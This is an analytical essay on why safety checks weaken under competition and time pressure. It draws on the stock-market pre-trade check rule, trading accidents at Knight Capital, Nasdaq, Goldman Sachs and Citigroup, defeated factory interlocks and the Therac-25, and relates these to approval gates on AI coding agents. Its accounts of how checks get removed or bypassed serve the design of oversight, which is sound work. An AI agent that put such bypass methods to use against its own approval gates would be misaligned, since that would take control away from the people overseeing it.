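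Garages also charged fixed prices, and competition made them more lenient. They too competed on quality, but to the owner of a polluting car, quality meant passing the test. Fixing the price strengthens competition over whatever else customers want, so it protects a check only if customers want the check to work.

Motorists and bond issuers pay for the checks on them, but other people breathe the exhaust or lose money on the bond if a check is too lenient. Becker and Milbourn contrast bond issuers' role with that of investors who use stock analysts' recommendations and indirectly provide the analysts' income. They cite research in which competition improved the analysts' work. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was wrong, whereas a bond may not mature until 20 years after its first rating. Either difference could explain the better result.

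The number of rivals doesn't explain why competition did harm in some cases and helped in others. In New York the first nearby rival did the most harm, but Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings in which a second agency's arrival made the ratings more informative. How firms respond to a new rival may matter more. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms isn't vulnerable to misconduct if those firms respond by specialising. A firm that serves customers who want strict checks has less reason to copy a lenient rival.

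### What this means for a developer choosing an agent

None of these studies covers AI agents, so any conclusion about them is an analogy.

A developer has mixed reasons to want a lenient gate. Developers dislike being interrupted over harmless commands, but they don't want an agent to delete the wrong folder. When the agent works on the developer's own files, the developer is therefore more like a patient, who gains if the check works, than like the owner of a dirty car, who wants what the test is meant to stop. The developer is closer to the car owner when a mistake would mainly harm an employer's customers, or when an employer judges the developer on speed.

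Shi and DiFranzo's review suggests that the quality of a gate is hard to see, while the prompts are obvious. Sellers also set their own prices, so they can compete on cost as well as on speed and the quality of the agent's work. For example, a seller could charge less by leaving out a model reviewer.

The closest match for AI agents is probably the English hospital market of the 1990s, where buyers had some interest in quality but could see prices much more clearly. The harm there was small. With agents it could be larger where most of the loss falls on outsiders, as in the emissions and credit-rating markets, or smaller if buyers had a trustworthy measure of the catch rate. Based on the New York results, the first signs of leniency may appear among new sellers and in products whose customers can easily leave.

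The analogy is weaker because a developer who dislikes approval prompts can often turn them off in the settings. A motorist can't switch off an emissions test, so a garage that wants to please the owner has to cheat. The seller of an agent can keep that developer as a customer without removing the prompts for everyone else, so a study that looked only at default settings would miss much of the leniency.

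A comparable study of agents would need to measure how many dangerous actions each product stops under the settings people actually use, and relate this to how easily its customers could switch to a rival. Agents that a company builds only for its own staff could serve as the comparison group, as the police and university garages did, because the company wouldn't lose sales by keeping their approval prompts.

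## What happened to pre-trade checks in the stock market?

Until 2011, some US stockbrokers let clients' computers send orders to an exchange without any check. This case is closer to AI agents than emissions tests or hospitals are, because the missing check stood between a program's decision and its action, and clients cared about every fraction of a second it would add. It also offers a rough test of the prediction that a common rule will bring back checks lost to competition, because in 2011 a single rule began requiring every broker to have them.

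### Trading under a broker's name

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. Each order carries a code that identifies the broker, who is legally responsible for it. By the late 2000s brokers were lending this code to clients. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), distinguished two ways of doing this when it adopted the new rule. With direct market access, a client's order passes through the broker's computers before it reaches the exchange, so the broker can stop it. With sponsored access, the client sends the order straight to the exchange under the broker's code. "Naked" access is sponsored access with no pre-trade check. Some brokers relied on their clients' word that they had suitable controls of their own.

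For firms whose programs competed to react first, the main attraction of bypassing the broker's computers was speed. When two traders offer the same price, an exchange normally fills the order that arrived first, and by 2010 the fastest systems responded in less than a millisecond. Sending an order through the broker's computers could lose a client the trade even if the check itself took very little time. The delay mattered mostly relative to other traders' delays, since the same traders would still come first if every order took half a millisecond longer.

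Sponsored access also helped clients keep their trading strategies confidential, and it could reduce their fees. Exchanges gave discounts for high volumes, and several clients sharing one broker's code could qualify together. The discounts didn't depend on skipping the check, so avoiding checks wasn't the only reason clients wanted sponsored access.

Naked access accounted for an estimated 38% of daily US share trading volume, according to a report by the consultancy Aite Group that the SEC cited. That may be too high, since Lime Brokerage, which wrote to the SEC in support of controls, gave a range of 10% to 38%. Lime added that naked access probably accounted for a much larger share of orders placed, because fast traders cancel many of their orders before anyone accepts them.

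The SEC also knew of brokers that refused to offer naked access because they thought it too risky. It warned that without a rule, these brokers could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. This is the same pressure as in the two-seller game. But the warning was a forecast, made in the part of the release that sets out the rule's benefits, and the SEC named no broker that had already given in. Some brokers were still refusing to sell naked access when it was already widespread, so at least some could resist the pressure, at least in the short run.

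Pre-trade checks seem to have disappeared from only one part of the market. The SEC expected that most of the 1,375 brokers the rule would cover would need few changes because they already ran adequate checks. Its staff heard that very few small brokers, if any, offered naked access. The unchecked volume therefore probably came from a limited number of brokers serving very active clients. That fits the competitive explanation, since sellers competing for customers would drop checks first for those who most dislike them.

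### What an unchecked program can do

The SEC gave the example of a trading program that malfunctions and sends the same order 1,000 times a second. Each order is for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000 of stock, so the program orders $6 million every second. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

That is the value of the orders. The loss depends on how many of them other traders accept and how far prices move before the broker can sell the shares, but the broker is responsible for all of the trades. The SEC classed a broker as small if it had no more than $500,000 in capital, and the program in the example would order that much stock in less than a tenth of a second. Nobody watching a screen could step in that quickly, so monitoring can't replace a pre-trade check here.

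Real errors had already happened. On September 30, 2008, Google's shares fell by as much as 93% after one firm sent many mistaken orders to an exchange. Nasdaq had to cancel many of the trades and correct both Google's closing price and the closing value of the Nasdaq 100 index. In its proposal for the rule, the SEC (2010) described two other cases. In December 2005, a trader at the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but typed an order to sell 610,000 shares for one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow anyone to cancel the resulting trade. In 2009, the American broker Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after another broker that traded through it went far over its credit limit. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest didn't respond in time and the trading continued until the close.

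A simple comparison with the market price would have stopped the Mizuho order. These cases are good evidence that pre-trade checks are worth having, but we can learn little from them about competition. The SEC did not report that the Google orders came through naked access, and Mizuho's trader typed the order by hand.

### One rule for every broker

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in January 2010 and adopted it that November. It took effect in stages between July and November 2011. A broker with access to an exchange must:

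- reject orders that would take a client over a preset credit limit, or the broker itself over a preset capital limit;
- reject orders whose price or size appears to be a mistake, and orders that appear to be duplicates;
- block orders that break trading rules, and let only authorised people use its trading systems;
- keep the checks under its own direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for clients that are brokers themselves;
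- review the checks at least once a year, after which its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The broker has to apply the limits before an order leaves and count orders sent rather than trades completed, which makes the limits stricter than they look. In one of the SEC's examples, a broker gives a client a $1 million limit across five exchanges. The broker can enforce this by setting a $200,000 limit at each exchange, but it can't then raise the limit at one, even if the client has used nothing at the other four. The SEC did allow brokers to discount orders that were unlikely to be filled, if they had a sound method for estimating this.

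The rule requires the checks to be "reasonably designed", but each broker sets its own limits to suit its business.

The SEC admitted that the checks would slow trading, raise trading costs and perhaps make it harder for investors to buy or sell quickly at a good price. One commenter warned that some small trading firms' programs would become unprofitable if their orders had to pass through a broker's system. The SEC accepted that the rule might reduce the number of small brokers, but judged that the benefits justified it.

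The SEC put the direct cost for the industry at about $114 million in the first year and $113 million a year after that, or a little over $80,000 per broker. Several firms thought this was far too low. One put the cost of building suitable systems at more than $2 million a year for a single company. The agency replied that its figure was an average, held down by the many brokers that already complied.

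Brokers, exchanges, investors and others sent 47 comment letters, and nearly all supported the general aim, as sellers in the two-seller game might. The broker Wedbush Securities asked for certain checks on all orders, sponsored or not, "thereby eliminating the performance or speed differential", which would encourage firms to use them. But supporting a general aim commits a commenter to little, and several of the other letters asked for a narrower rule.

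A common rule also had to cover every exchange. Shares in the same company trade on many exchanges, so traders who dislike one exchange's rules can send their orders to another. The SEC cited this risk, which it called "regulatory arbitrage", as a reason for a single standard. Nasdaq had won approval for its own rule on sponsored access in January 2010 but delayed it for almost a year.

The rule made naked access illegal, but not every broker complied. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that Wedbush itself agreed in November 2014 to pay $2.44 million and admitted breaking the rule. Wedbush had given market access to thousands of "essentially anonymous" traders. Brokers earn money from the clients they give access to, so winning or keeping business is a plausible motive, though the SEC didn't need to prove one. In the two-seller game, Wedbush's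 letter is consistent with its later conduct, because a firm can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still gain by breaking it.

### Making the check faster

After 2011 brokers could no longer legally skip the checks to attract fast traders, but they could still compete by running them faster. Technology companies began selling equipment based on field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. Such a chip can compare an order's price, size and credit use with stored limits as the order passes through it. This takes around a microsecond (a millionth of a second) or less. Software on a general-purpose processor usually takes longer, and its delays vary more.

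Brokers and their suppliers then competed to lower the cost of the gate (c in the earlier inequality), because the law had stopped them from competing by removing it. Smaller brokers could rent the technology. The SEC estimated that a broker would pay an outside supplier up to about $4,000 a month for each exchange or other trading venue, or $96,000 a year for two.

However, the need for speed limits what a check can do. A circuit can quickly compare an order with a stored number, but judging whether the order makes sense for this client today takes more information and time. Traders who pay for the fastest check are therefore likely to get a simple one, whose value depends heavily on whether somebody chose sensible limits and applied them in the right place.

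### Knight Capital, 2012

An error on August 1, 2012 cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, more than $460 million. The firm had limits, but they were in the wrong place to prevent the loss. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error in detail.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits each customer order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight meant the code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

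When the market opened, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once an order was filled. Knight had moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and hadn't retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending new orders for customer orders that had already been filled. It produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

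Knight had pre-trade checks, but most came before the router. The 212 orders passed because there was nothing wrong with them. The error arose later, and Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The router had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, as these had been. A check that approves an AI agent's plan but not the commands that follow would also miss errors that arise after approval.

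The unwanted shares piled up in an account whose $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight relied on a person to watch the totals on a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those too.

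The cause was poor design and maintenance. Haste may have contributed, because Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that the SEC had approved only on July 3 and that began on August 1. But the SEC did not blame the deadline or mention rivalry, and it found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011. Knight had a commercial motive, because it wanted its customers to be able to join the programme, but there's no sign that it dropped a check to make that possible.

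Knight lost $460 million of its own money, so losses that fell on other people can't explain its failure either. Some other traders got worse prices that morning, and others got better ones. The SEC (2013) then fined Knight $12 million in the first case brought under the market access rule. The SEC had expected the rule to cost the entire industry about $113 million a year, roughly a quarter of Knight's loss. A firm with a strong financial reason to keep its checks working can still fail to do so if it doesn't know that one is broken. Knight's missing counter had no visible effect for seven years, much as Rasmussen would have predicted for a backup protection that nobody was relying on.

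Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. When its compliance staff reviewed the firm's checks for the new rule, they mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that each worked as intended, then concluded that Knight complied.

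### Nasdaq and the Facebook offering, 2012

Nasdaq deliberately removed a check on May 18, 2012, during the auction to set the opening price of Facebook's shares after a $16 billion offering. The auction program collected orders and calculated a price, and the check then tested whether investors had cancelled any orders in the meantime. If they had, the program had to recalculate.

With enough cancellations, this loop could repeat forever. The risk was greatest when many orders and cancellations arrived in quick succession, according to an SEC finding quoted by Courthouse News. Nasdaq had tested the system with only 40,000 orders. On the day of the Facebook IPO it received more than 496,000, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines NASDAQ for Violations Surrounding Facebook IPO*, and the auction got stuck.

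Senior managers held an emergency conference call. Engineers told them that the validation check was blocking the auction but couldn't identify the cause. They proposed switching to a duplicate system without the code that ran the check. According to Seward & Kissel's summary of the SEC's allegations, officials understood that the auction would then include orders that investors had cancelled, and planned for Nasdaq itself to take the other side of the mismatched trades, which the exchange's rules didn't allow.

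The managers went ahead, and trading began at 11:30. But the auction had used a list of orders that was 19 minutes old. The SEC (2013) found that the list left out more than 38,000 orders, and that about 30,000 of these stayed stuck in the system for more than two hours. Officials had noticed shortly before the auction finished that its totals didn't match those in Nasdaq's other systems, but they didn't stop. Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty, then the largest for an exchange.

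In one sense the managers removed a working check, because the orders had changed each time and every calculation was out of date. But the check also prevented the auction from finishing. Keeping it would have meant postponing the start of trading until somebody understood the fault, and the managers rejected that option.

The SEC blamed both poor design, which caused the loop, and haste, which led Nasdaq to remove the check. Treasury & Risk's *Software Blamed for Nasdaq Glitch* (2012) reports that Nasdaq itself blamed "poor design". Competition may have added to the haste, because exchanges compete for companies' listings and postponing the start of one of the largest offerings in history would have made Nasdaq less attractive to other companies. But investors, banks and journalists were all waiting for the shares to open, so an exchange with no competitors would have felt much of the same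 pressure.

### Goldman Sachs, 2013

On August 20, 2013, a pre-trade check at the bank Goldman Sachs detected a real error and stopped it, and then staff switched the check off. Goldman had introduced a function that was supposed to hold its own options orders inside its system until a matching client order arrived. (An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a set price.) A configuration mistake instead turned Goldman's orders into live orders, each priced at $1, and sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour.

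Goldman had automatic blocks, which it called circuit breakers, that cut off outgoing messages when too many were sent in a short time. Staff repeatedly lifted these blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* (2015). Trades covering 150 million shares went through soon after the opening.

The SEC (2015) found that some of the employees responsible for the blocks hadn't received or fully understood the policy on lifting them. Goldman had also set much wider price limits for options orders before the market opened than during normal hours. Limits like the normal ones would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders even after the blocks were lifted.

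The SEC identified poor design and poor training as the causes, but it did not say why the staff kept lifting the blocks. If the blocks often stopped legitimate orders, the staff might have assumed that this was another false alarm, or they may have been rushing to prepare for the opening. Either could happen at a firm with no competitors.

Goldman also had a limit on the total capital it could put at risk, but it calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders that exceeded the limit. The runaway program in the SEC's earlier example would order $10.8 billion of stock between calculations.

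Goldman could have lost $500 million, but it lost only $38 million because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under rules for obvious errors. These rules are sensible, since few people would want one typing mistake to bankrupt a firm. But they also reduce a firm's share of the loss, and so its reason to pay for better checks. Goldman bore less than 8% of the possible loss, and the SEC's $7 million penalty raised that to only 9%.

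### Citigroup in London, 2022

British regulators found a different weakness at Citigroup, whose controls combined automatic blocks with warnings that a trader could dismiss. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

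The order had set off 711 alerts. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, they all appeared in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. Of these alerts, 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft blocks, which are warnings a trader can dismiss. The trader dismissed the soft blocks without scrolling through the list, as the system allowed. Reading every line at five seconds each would have taken about an hour.

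Citigroup had the information it needed to prevent the error, since $444 billion is more than 7,000 times what the trader intended and an absurd amount for one basket of shares. But its system had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The Bank notes that such a block would have stopped the whole order. A single line giving the total would also have been much more useful to the trader than 711 alerts about parts of the basket.

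Poor design was the main cause of Citigroup's mistaken sale. The regulators' explanation doesn't mention rivalry or a deadline, although the person who dismissed 646 warnings at once was presumably in a hurry. The regulators imposed the two fines under British rules rather than the American one. LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* (2024) gives the amounts as £27.8 million and £33.9 million.

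Citigroup's case is also the only one of the four with figures for how much the checks stopped. The hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken order by value. The selling program then worked slowly enough for the trader to cancel most of the rest, though nobody had designed it as a safety device.

### Why rivalry is hard to find in these cases

The four cases give only limited support to the idea that competition has little effect on checks once a rule requires them. A regulator has to show that a firm's controls were inadequate but doesn't have to show why the firm neglected them. The American firms settled the charges, so there was no trial that might have revealed their motives. Competition could also have weakened the checks years before the accidents, by keeping testing budgets small or by making managers reluctant to set limits that might reject a good client's order. An investigation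 that begins with the day of the accident would probably miss this.

The cases also include only failures. Firms don't publish how many mistaken orders their checks stop, so we can't calculate what share the industry catches or tell whether that share rose after 2011. A fair test of the rule would compare the rate of serious errors before and after it took effect, at brokers that had offered naked access and at brokers that hadn't.

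The cases show that a firm can meet a requirement to have a pre-trade check without having one that works. The rule covered whether an order had to wait for a check, which was the difference clients could see between brokers. The quality of the check was much harder to see, even for the firm's own managers, and the rule left most of the details to them. Knight's managers thought they complied. Citigroup's system displayed hundreds of warnings, and anyone counting its safeguards would have thought it was well protected.

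### When a regulator chooses a looser rule

The US futures market went in a different direction. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as oil or a share index, at a set price on a later date. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these contracts, proposed detailed rules called Regulation AT. They would have required trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges each to run pre-trade checks, including limits on the size of orders and on how often a program could send them. A 2016 revision reduced the three layers of checks to two. Many firms objected strongly to a provision that would have let the CFTC see their trading programs' source code without a subpoena.

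In 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and adopted three general principles instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. They must put all electronic orders through pre-trade checks reasonably designed to do the same. They must also promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The CFTC argued that exchanges and trading firms had already developed their own checks, and that detailed requirements would soon be out of date.

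Regulation AT had never taken effect, so abandoning it removed no existing check, and every electronic order still had to pass one. But the CFTC gave up the guarantee of a second, independent check and most of its control over what the checks contain. Knight's losses support requiring the second check, because an exchange can't easily tell that a broker is filling the same customer's order thousands of times. Knight was already subject to a fairly detailed rule, though, so its losses are also a reason not to rely on detailed rules.

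Leaving the checks to exchanges may be less risky for futures than for shares. A US futures contract usually trades on only one exchange, so a trader who dislikes that exchange's checks can't trade the same contract elsewhere, and the exchange has less reason to relax its checks to keep business. A trader in shares can go to another exchange. In 2010 the SEC welcomed exchanges' checks as an addition but rejected suggestions that exchanges, rather than brokers, should be responsible for the checks. At the start of 2025, more than 13 years after brokers first had to comply, the common rule, Rule 15c3-5, still had the text adopted in 2010.

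## Why do factories defeat the interlocks on their machines?

A machine operator can often disable an interlock in minutes with a screwdriver, whereas a stock trader usually can't switch off a broker's pre-trade check. Factories are therefore useful evidence of how people treat a check they can remove themselves. Developers can remove an agent's checks in a similar way by writing broad allow rules.

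### How people defeat an interlock

A milling machine, which shapes metal with a spinning cutter, usually has a door between the cutter and the operator. On many machines, the door has a metal tongue and the frame has a switch with a matching slot. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the slot. The machine can run only while the tongue is there, so opening the door stops the machine or keeps it from starting. Some of these interlocks also keep the door locked until the moving parts have stopped.

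The switch detects the tongue rather than the door, so an operator can run the machine with the door open by unscrewing the tongue, or taking a spare one, and pushing it into the switch. Safety engineers call this "defeating" a safeguard. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for Germany's statutory accident insurers, uses the term for any way of making a safeguard ineffective so that people can use the machine without necessary protection or in a way its designer didn't intend. That includes bridging a switch, taking off a fixed cover or changing the control software.

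Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and 90% of the defeats were quick to undo. Switch manufacturers privately told the researchers that they sold far more actuators than switches.

### What the 37% counts

The study's best-known figure, that 37% of safeguards were defeated, comes from 940 questionnaires, mostly completed at training centres. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other staff and managers on training courses. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that respondents thought 14% of safeguards were permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. Company safety specialists gave a lower total of just under a third.

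The 37% figure is an average of people's estimates of the share of safeguards defeated in metalworking; nobody counted them. Later summaries differ on what the figure measures. A press release from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, applies it to "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines", but the study covered only metalworking, and respondents estimated the percentage of safeguards, as the questionnaire reprinted in DGUV's *Anhang A* shows. The percentage of machines affected can be different. If an operator defeats one of a machine's four safeguards, only a quarter of its safeguards are defeated, but the whole machine counts as affected.

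The other part of the study covered 202 actual machines, all with a defeated safeguard. Inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when staff pointed one out. These cases can therefore help explain why people defeat safeguards, but not how often they do.

### Why operators did it

When Apfeld and colleagues asked the 940 respondents for reasons, 22% of the answers mentioned saving time, 14% mentioned time or performance pressure, and 7% mentioned higher output. Convenience and badly designed machines were also common answers. At the 202 machines, about a quarter of operators said defeating the safeguard made the work faster or more productive, and about as many said it let them see the work better.

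A safeguard can get in the way of the job it is supposed to make safe. One firm used a computer-controlled milling machine, built in 2001 to the relevant European standard, to finish large moulds. Before each job, the operator had to bring the cutter by hand to a starting point inside the mould, which was hard to see through the door's window. With the door open, the machine's setting-up mode limited the cutter to 50 revolutions a minute, but the cutter needed at least 5,000 to avoid breaking when it touched the metal. The firm therefore kept a spare tongue in the door switch all the time, so that the machine registered the door as closed even when it was open.

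Many of the other machines had similar problems. Operators had defeated safeguards on 100 of them for automatic running, and 60 of these had no safe way to do the manual work that running them required. Operators had also defeated safeguards on 82 machines for special tasks such as setting up, and 63 of these had no safe way to do those tasks. The report's overview gives a lower share of machines without a safe method, 30% to 40%, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

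Poor design is only part of the explanation. On the other 40 machines in automatic running, operators defeated the safeguard even though a safe method existed. When they had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they left it defeated for automatic running in more than two-thirds of cases.

The operators probably didn't think they were taking much of a risk. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the added danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because someone who has worked beside an open door a thousand times without injury comes to think that nothing will happen. The 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on these 202 machines suggest that the inspectors weren't just being too cautious, though the defeated safeguards weren't necessarily the only cause.

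### The survey of 2020 to 2022

The insurers repeated the survey with a broader group. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, just under 70% of them safety professionals. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of the machines in their companies had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. In wood and metalworking, the total was 39.6%. Permanent cases are especially dangerous because a colleague may use the machine without knowing that its safeguard has been defeated.

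Respondents said people defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, most often, with 45.4% describing this as frequent or permanent. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam. Light barriers are less of a nuisance because operators don't have to open or close them.

Respondents most often named finding and clearing faults (63.3%) as an occasion for defeating interlocks, followed by setting up and repair, at just over half each. In all three, the worker often needs to watch the machine move from close by, which an interlocked door prevents.

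The two sets of figures look like a fall from 37% to 27.2%, but they measure different things.

| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All sectors |
| What they estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% (39.6% in wood and metal) |

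The closest comparison, wood and metal working, seems to show a slight rise, but a machine counts as affected if just one of its safeguards is defeated. If every machine had two safeguards and workers defeated each one independently 20% of the time, 36% of machines would have at least one defeated safeguard. The later 39.6% could therefore reflect a substantial improvement since 2006, or none, depending on how many safeguards each machine has and whether workers tend to defeat them together.

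In the later survey, 57.3% of respondents thought that the defeating of interlocks had declined over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had increased. This is some evidence of progress, but only 71.2% of respondents had worked for more than ten years, so many of the others were judging a period they hadn't fully seen.

### Managers who know

Half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, and only 16.9% could definitely say that no superior had been aware of one. DGUV treats the first group as working at companies where managers tolerate defeating safeguards. That group estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, and 36.8% of the group reported an accident caused by defeating. The figures for the second group were 22.9% and 17.9%.

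Managers' attitudes may well matter, but these figures don't prove it. A manager who discovers a spare tongue and confiscates it also counts as "aware" of the case. The more safeguards workers defeat, the more likely a manager is to come across one, so frequent defeating could produce the correlation even if managers had no influence. Managers also learn about defeated safeguards from accidents.

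Defeated interlocks are also linked to company size. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees put the share of machines with defeated interlocks at 37.1%, compared with 23.1% in firms with 250 or more. They were also more likely to know of a superior who was aware of the practice (59.1% against 45%), even though a large firm has more machines and so more chances for at least one such case. In small firms, 34% of respondents said the company considered the problem when buying machines, compared with 65.2% in large firms. But firms of different sizes may also do different work on different machines, and only 14% of respondents came from small firms.

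All of these numbers come from volunteers whom DGUV recruited at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media advertisements. People who had seen a serious case may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the estimates. Companies that send staff to safety seminars may also be more careful than average, which would lower them. Because both biases are possible, the 27.2% figure is best treated as a sign that the practice is common rather than as a precise estimate.

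### Is competition to blame?

Neither survey included questions about rival firms. Respondents described pressures from inside the factory: production targets, awkward doors, and faults that the operator had to clear quickly. This fits Rasmussen's account of drift, in which people save effort whether or not their employer has competitors.

Competition may still be behind some of the targets. *Anmerkungen zu den Ergebnissen der Studie aus Sicht der Industrie*, a set of industry comments on the 2006 study, is by Bornemann, a development manager at the machine-tool maker Deckel Maho. Bornemann writes that customers need to produce economically to compete internationally, and that they bypass the safeguards if the machine's operating modes don't allow the job. But a state-owned workshop with a delivery date would have much the same reason to bypass them. Comparing public and private workshops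 would help, as the comparison with police garages did in the New York emissions study. DGUV's later survey included some public-sector respondents, but it gives separate results only for the three private-sector groups with more than 100 answers.

Factories defeat interlocks more because operators think the danger is low than because the losses fall on other people. Colleagues can be hurt, and the employer gets much of the extra output, but the operator who opens the door is usually the one standing in front of the cutter. Operators would have good reason to keep the guard if they thought the danger was high.

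Competition among machine manufacturers could either strengthen or weaken the safeguards. In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to defeat the safeguard, and in 10 the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or code. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen manufacturers' staff defeat safeguards, most often during installation and test runs. This can let a manufacturer sell a machine that complies with the law and still please a customer who dislikes the guard. But some of these staff may just have wanted to finish the installation.

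In another of the industry comments, Friedrich Adams and Frank Schmidt, of the switch makers Elan and Schmersal, report that hardly any customers asked for switches with individually coded actuators, which are harder to defeat. They say the obstacle was logistics rather than price, since many such switches cost no more. But they also argue that a machine whose guards don't slow the work is more productive and therefore easier to sell. If they are right, competition should favour such guards, provided buyers can recognise them.

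A rule that applied to every manufacturer didn't solve the problem. European law has required new machines to meet basic safety requirements since 1995, yet 58% of the defeated machines in the 2006 study dated from that year or later. Apfeld and colleagues suspect that manufacturers were unsure how to comply, so they just enclosed their machines. Jens Rothenburg and Thomas Rupp of the switch maker Euchner also write that manufacturers tend to guard more than necessary to avoid any risk. The study's sample wasn't random, and newer machines may just have been more common. Still, if operators defeat interlocks mainly to save effort, rather than because of competition, one would expect them to get around guards even when a rule puts guards on every new machine.

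### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

The insurers' main remedy is to design machines so that nobody gains by defeating the guard. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* offers an online tool for assessing the incentive to do so. For each task and operating mode, the assessor asks whether the task is possible with the safeguard working and whether it would be faster, easier or more precise without it. If the incentive is high, DGUV considers the machine unsafe and says companies must not operate it. The manufacturer and employer are therefore responsible for correcting a guard that operators have a strong incentive to defeat, though operators are still expected not to defeat it.

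ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, takes the same approach. Designers first look for reasons workers might defeat the interlock and try to remove them, for instance by adding a safe mode for setting up. If a reason remains, they make the interlock harder to defeat. They can hide the switch, use a coded actuator, or program the machine to stop if the switch doesn't register the door opening when it should.

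The order matters because determined operators can get past most obstacles. Gerhard Dieterle and Manfred Koch of the sensor maker SICK warn in the industry comments that a tamper-resistant door switch may only lead someone to bridge the circuit in the electrical cabinet, out of sight. A passing inspector can at least see an open door with a spare tongue in the switch.

Deckel Maho tried to remove the reason for defeating interlocks by offering an optional mode called "process observation". It lets trained staff with a key watch the cutter through an open door while the machine runs at reduced speed with automatic tool changes off. Bornemann reports that defeated safeguards became rare on machines with this mode, but this is a manufacturer's account of its own product, without published figures. The mode is more dangerous than working with the door closed, and Apfeld and colleagues found that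 operators often misused it where it was available. It replaced an uncontrolled bypass with a limited one, which is probably safer if it doesn't become the normal way to work.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* tests a more detailed assessment in four companies. The tool lists 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard, including poor visibility, false alarms and managers who tolerate bypassing. It rated the probability of bypassing one conveyor enclosure as "high" when workers had to clear a jam but "moderate" during weekly cleaning, a difference that a single rating for the guard would have hidden. The companies' safety staff judged whether the tool was useful and its ratings accurate, so the test provides little evidence about whether using it reduces bypassing.

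### The Therac-25

The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation, itself left out the interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, several of them fatal.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger beam at equipment that converted and spread it, so firing that beam with the equipment out of place was extremely dangerous. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, relied mainly on software. The same software therefore controlled the machine and checked that it was safe, so one programming error could affect both jobs. *The Therac-25 Incidents*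 points out that the company's first safety analysis didn't cover the software.

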